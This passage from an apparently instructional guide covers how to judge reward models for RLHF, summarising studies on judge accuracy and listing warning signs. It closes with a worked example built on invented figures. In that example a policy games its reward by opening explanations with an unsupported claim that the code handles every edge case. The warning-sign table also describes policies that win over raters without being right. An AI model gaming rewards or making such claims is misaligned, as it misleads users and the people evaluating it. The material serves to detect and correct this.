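| Trained on other models' outputs | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. Accuracy still matters in longer runs because, with an inaccurate reward model, the true reward stops rising sooner and may then fall. A standard benchmark would rank the first two reward models in the wrong order for this policy because it tests them on other models' outputs.

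A judge can also make the right choice for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse at general tasks, science, coding and following instructions. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Another language model assessed the reasons, and the experiment doesn't prove that unsound reasons caused the decline, but it is still worth reading a judge's reasons as well as measuring its accuracy.

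Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than judges that answered immediately. Yet the immediate judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. The gold model that rated the policies also answered immediately, so it may have given higher ratings to policies trained by judges like itself. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose those from the immediate judges' policies 42 times, which is too close to half to show which policies were better. Highly rated policies could also lack variety. In one case, 94% of a policy's stories began with the same line.

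Better accuracy measures may help a little. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting each mistake by how much it would harm training. This weighted measure usually predicted the final policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but it could still predict it poorly. Short training runs, with people comparing the results, are therefore a better way to choose between two decent reward models.

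### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy is far below rater agreement | Too few comparisons, noisy labels or a weak reward model | Check the labels, then add data or use a larger reward model |
| Held-out accuracy is above the expected ceiling | The same requests in the training and test sets | Split the data again by request |
| Padding or praise raises the reward | The reward model has learned a shortcut | Add pairs in which the padded or flattering reply loses |
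| The policy's replies all get similar rewards | Replies of equal quality, or a reward model that can't separate them | Have raters compare some of these replies |
| KL distance grows but the reward doesn't | Changes unrelated to the reward, or unstable training | Go back a snapshot and train more slowly |
| One reward model's score pulls ahead of the other's | The policy is exploiting errors in one of them | Return to where they agreed and collect new comparisons |
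| Both scores rise but the human win rate stalls | A shortcut both have learned, or gains too small for raters to see | Compare snapshots directly and read the replies |
| Replies start to sound alike | The policy has found a formula the judge likes | Test whether the formula alone raises the reward |
| The human win rate rises but outcome checks get worse | The policy is persuading raters without being right | Stop, and add the outcome check to the reward |
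| New raters are less impressed than the old ones | The policy has learned one group's tastes | Recruit a wider group |

### When the reward rises but the win rate stalls

Suppose the coding team saves a snapshot of the assistant every 100 training steps. Reward model A supplies the training reward, and reward model B was trained on separate comparisons by the same programmers. At each snapshot, programmers compare 100 of its explanations with the starting model's, and both reward models score the same explanations. The team also sends the assistant 100 requests that leave open how to treat the noon bookings, and counts how many explanations mention the assumption the assistant made. The figures below are invented.

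| Step | Gain on A | Gain on B | Win rate predicted by A | Human win rate | Mentions the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 50% |
| 200 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 71% | 66% | 62% |
| 300 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 79% | 67% | 55% |
| 400 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 85% | 66% | 41% |

The gap between the predicted and human win rates at step 200 could be chance, but the 19-point gap at step 400 is too large to be chance. Different prompts can't explain it, because the reward models and the programmers judged the same explanations. The second reward model's score is of little use as a warning, since it rises almost as fast as the first's.

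The team next has programmers directly compare explanations from steps 200 and 400. Reward model A predicts that the later explanations will win 69% of the time, but they win only 48 of 100 comparisons. The programmers notice that most of the later explanations open with an assurance that the code handles every edge case. Adding that sentence to 50 old explanations raises the reward by 0.6 on A and 0.5 on B. Confident explanations in the original comparisons were probably better for other reasons, and both reward models learned to reward the confidence.

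The team should go back to step 200, when the win rate was near its peak and the assistant mentioned its assumption most often. The team can then collect comparisons of explanations from steps 300 and 400, add pairs in which an unsupported assurance loses, and retrain both reward models. It should resume training only when an unsupported assurance no longer raises the reward.

These checks take 500 comparisons, or about 42 hours, which is most of the time the team set aside for comparisons. The team could save about 17 hours by skipping the human comparisons at steps 100 and 300. After using the judgements as a test, the team can add them to the training data for the next reward model, as long as it uses new judgements for the next test.

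If the win rate still doesn't move after the repair, a five-minute comparison may no longer be enough to tell which explanation is better. The team can then use the clarity tests to decide. If programmers predict the function's output no better from the new explanations than from those at step 200, the team should release the step 200 version.
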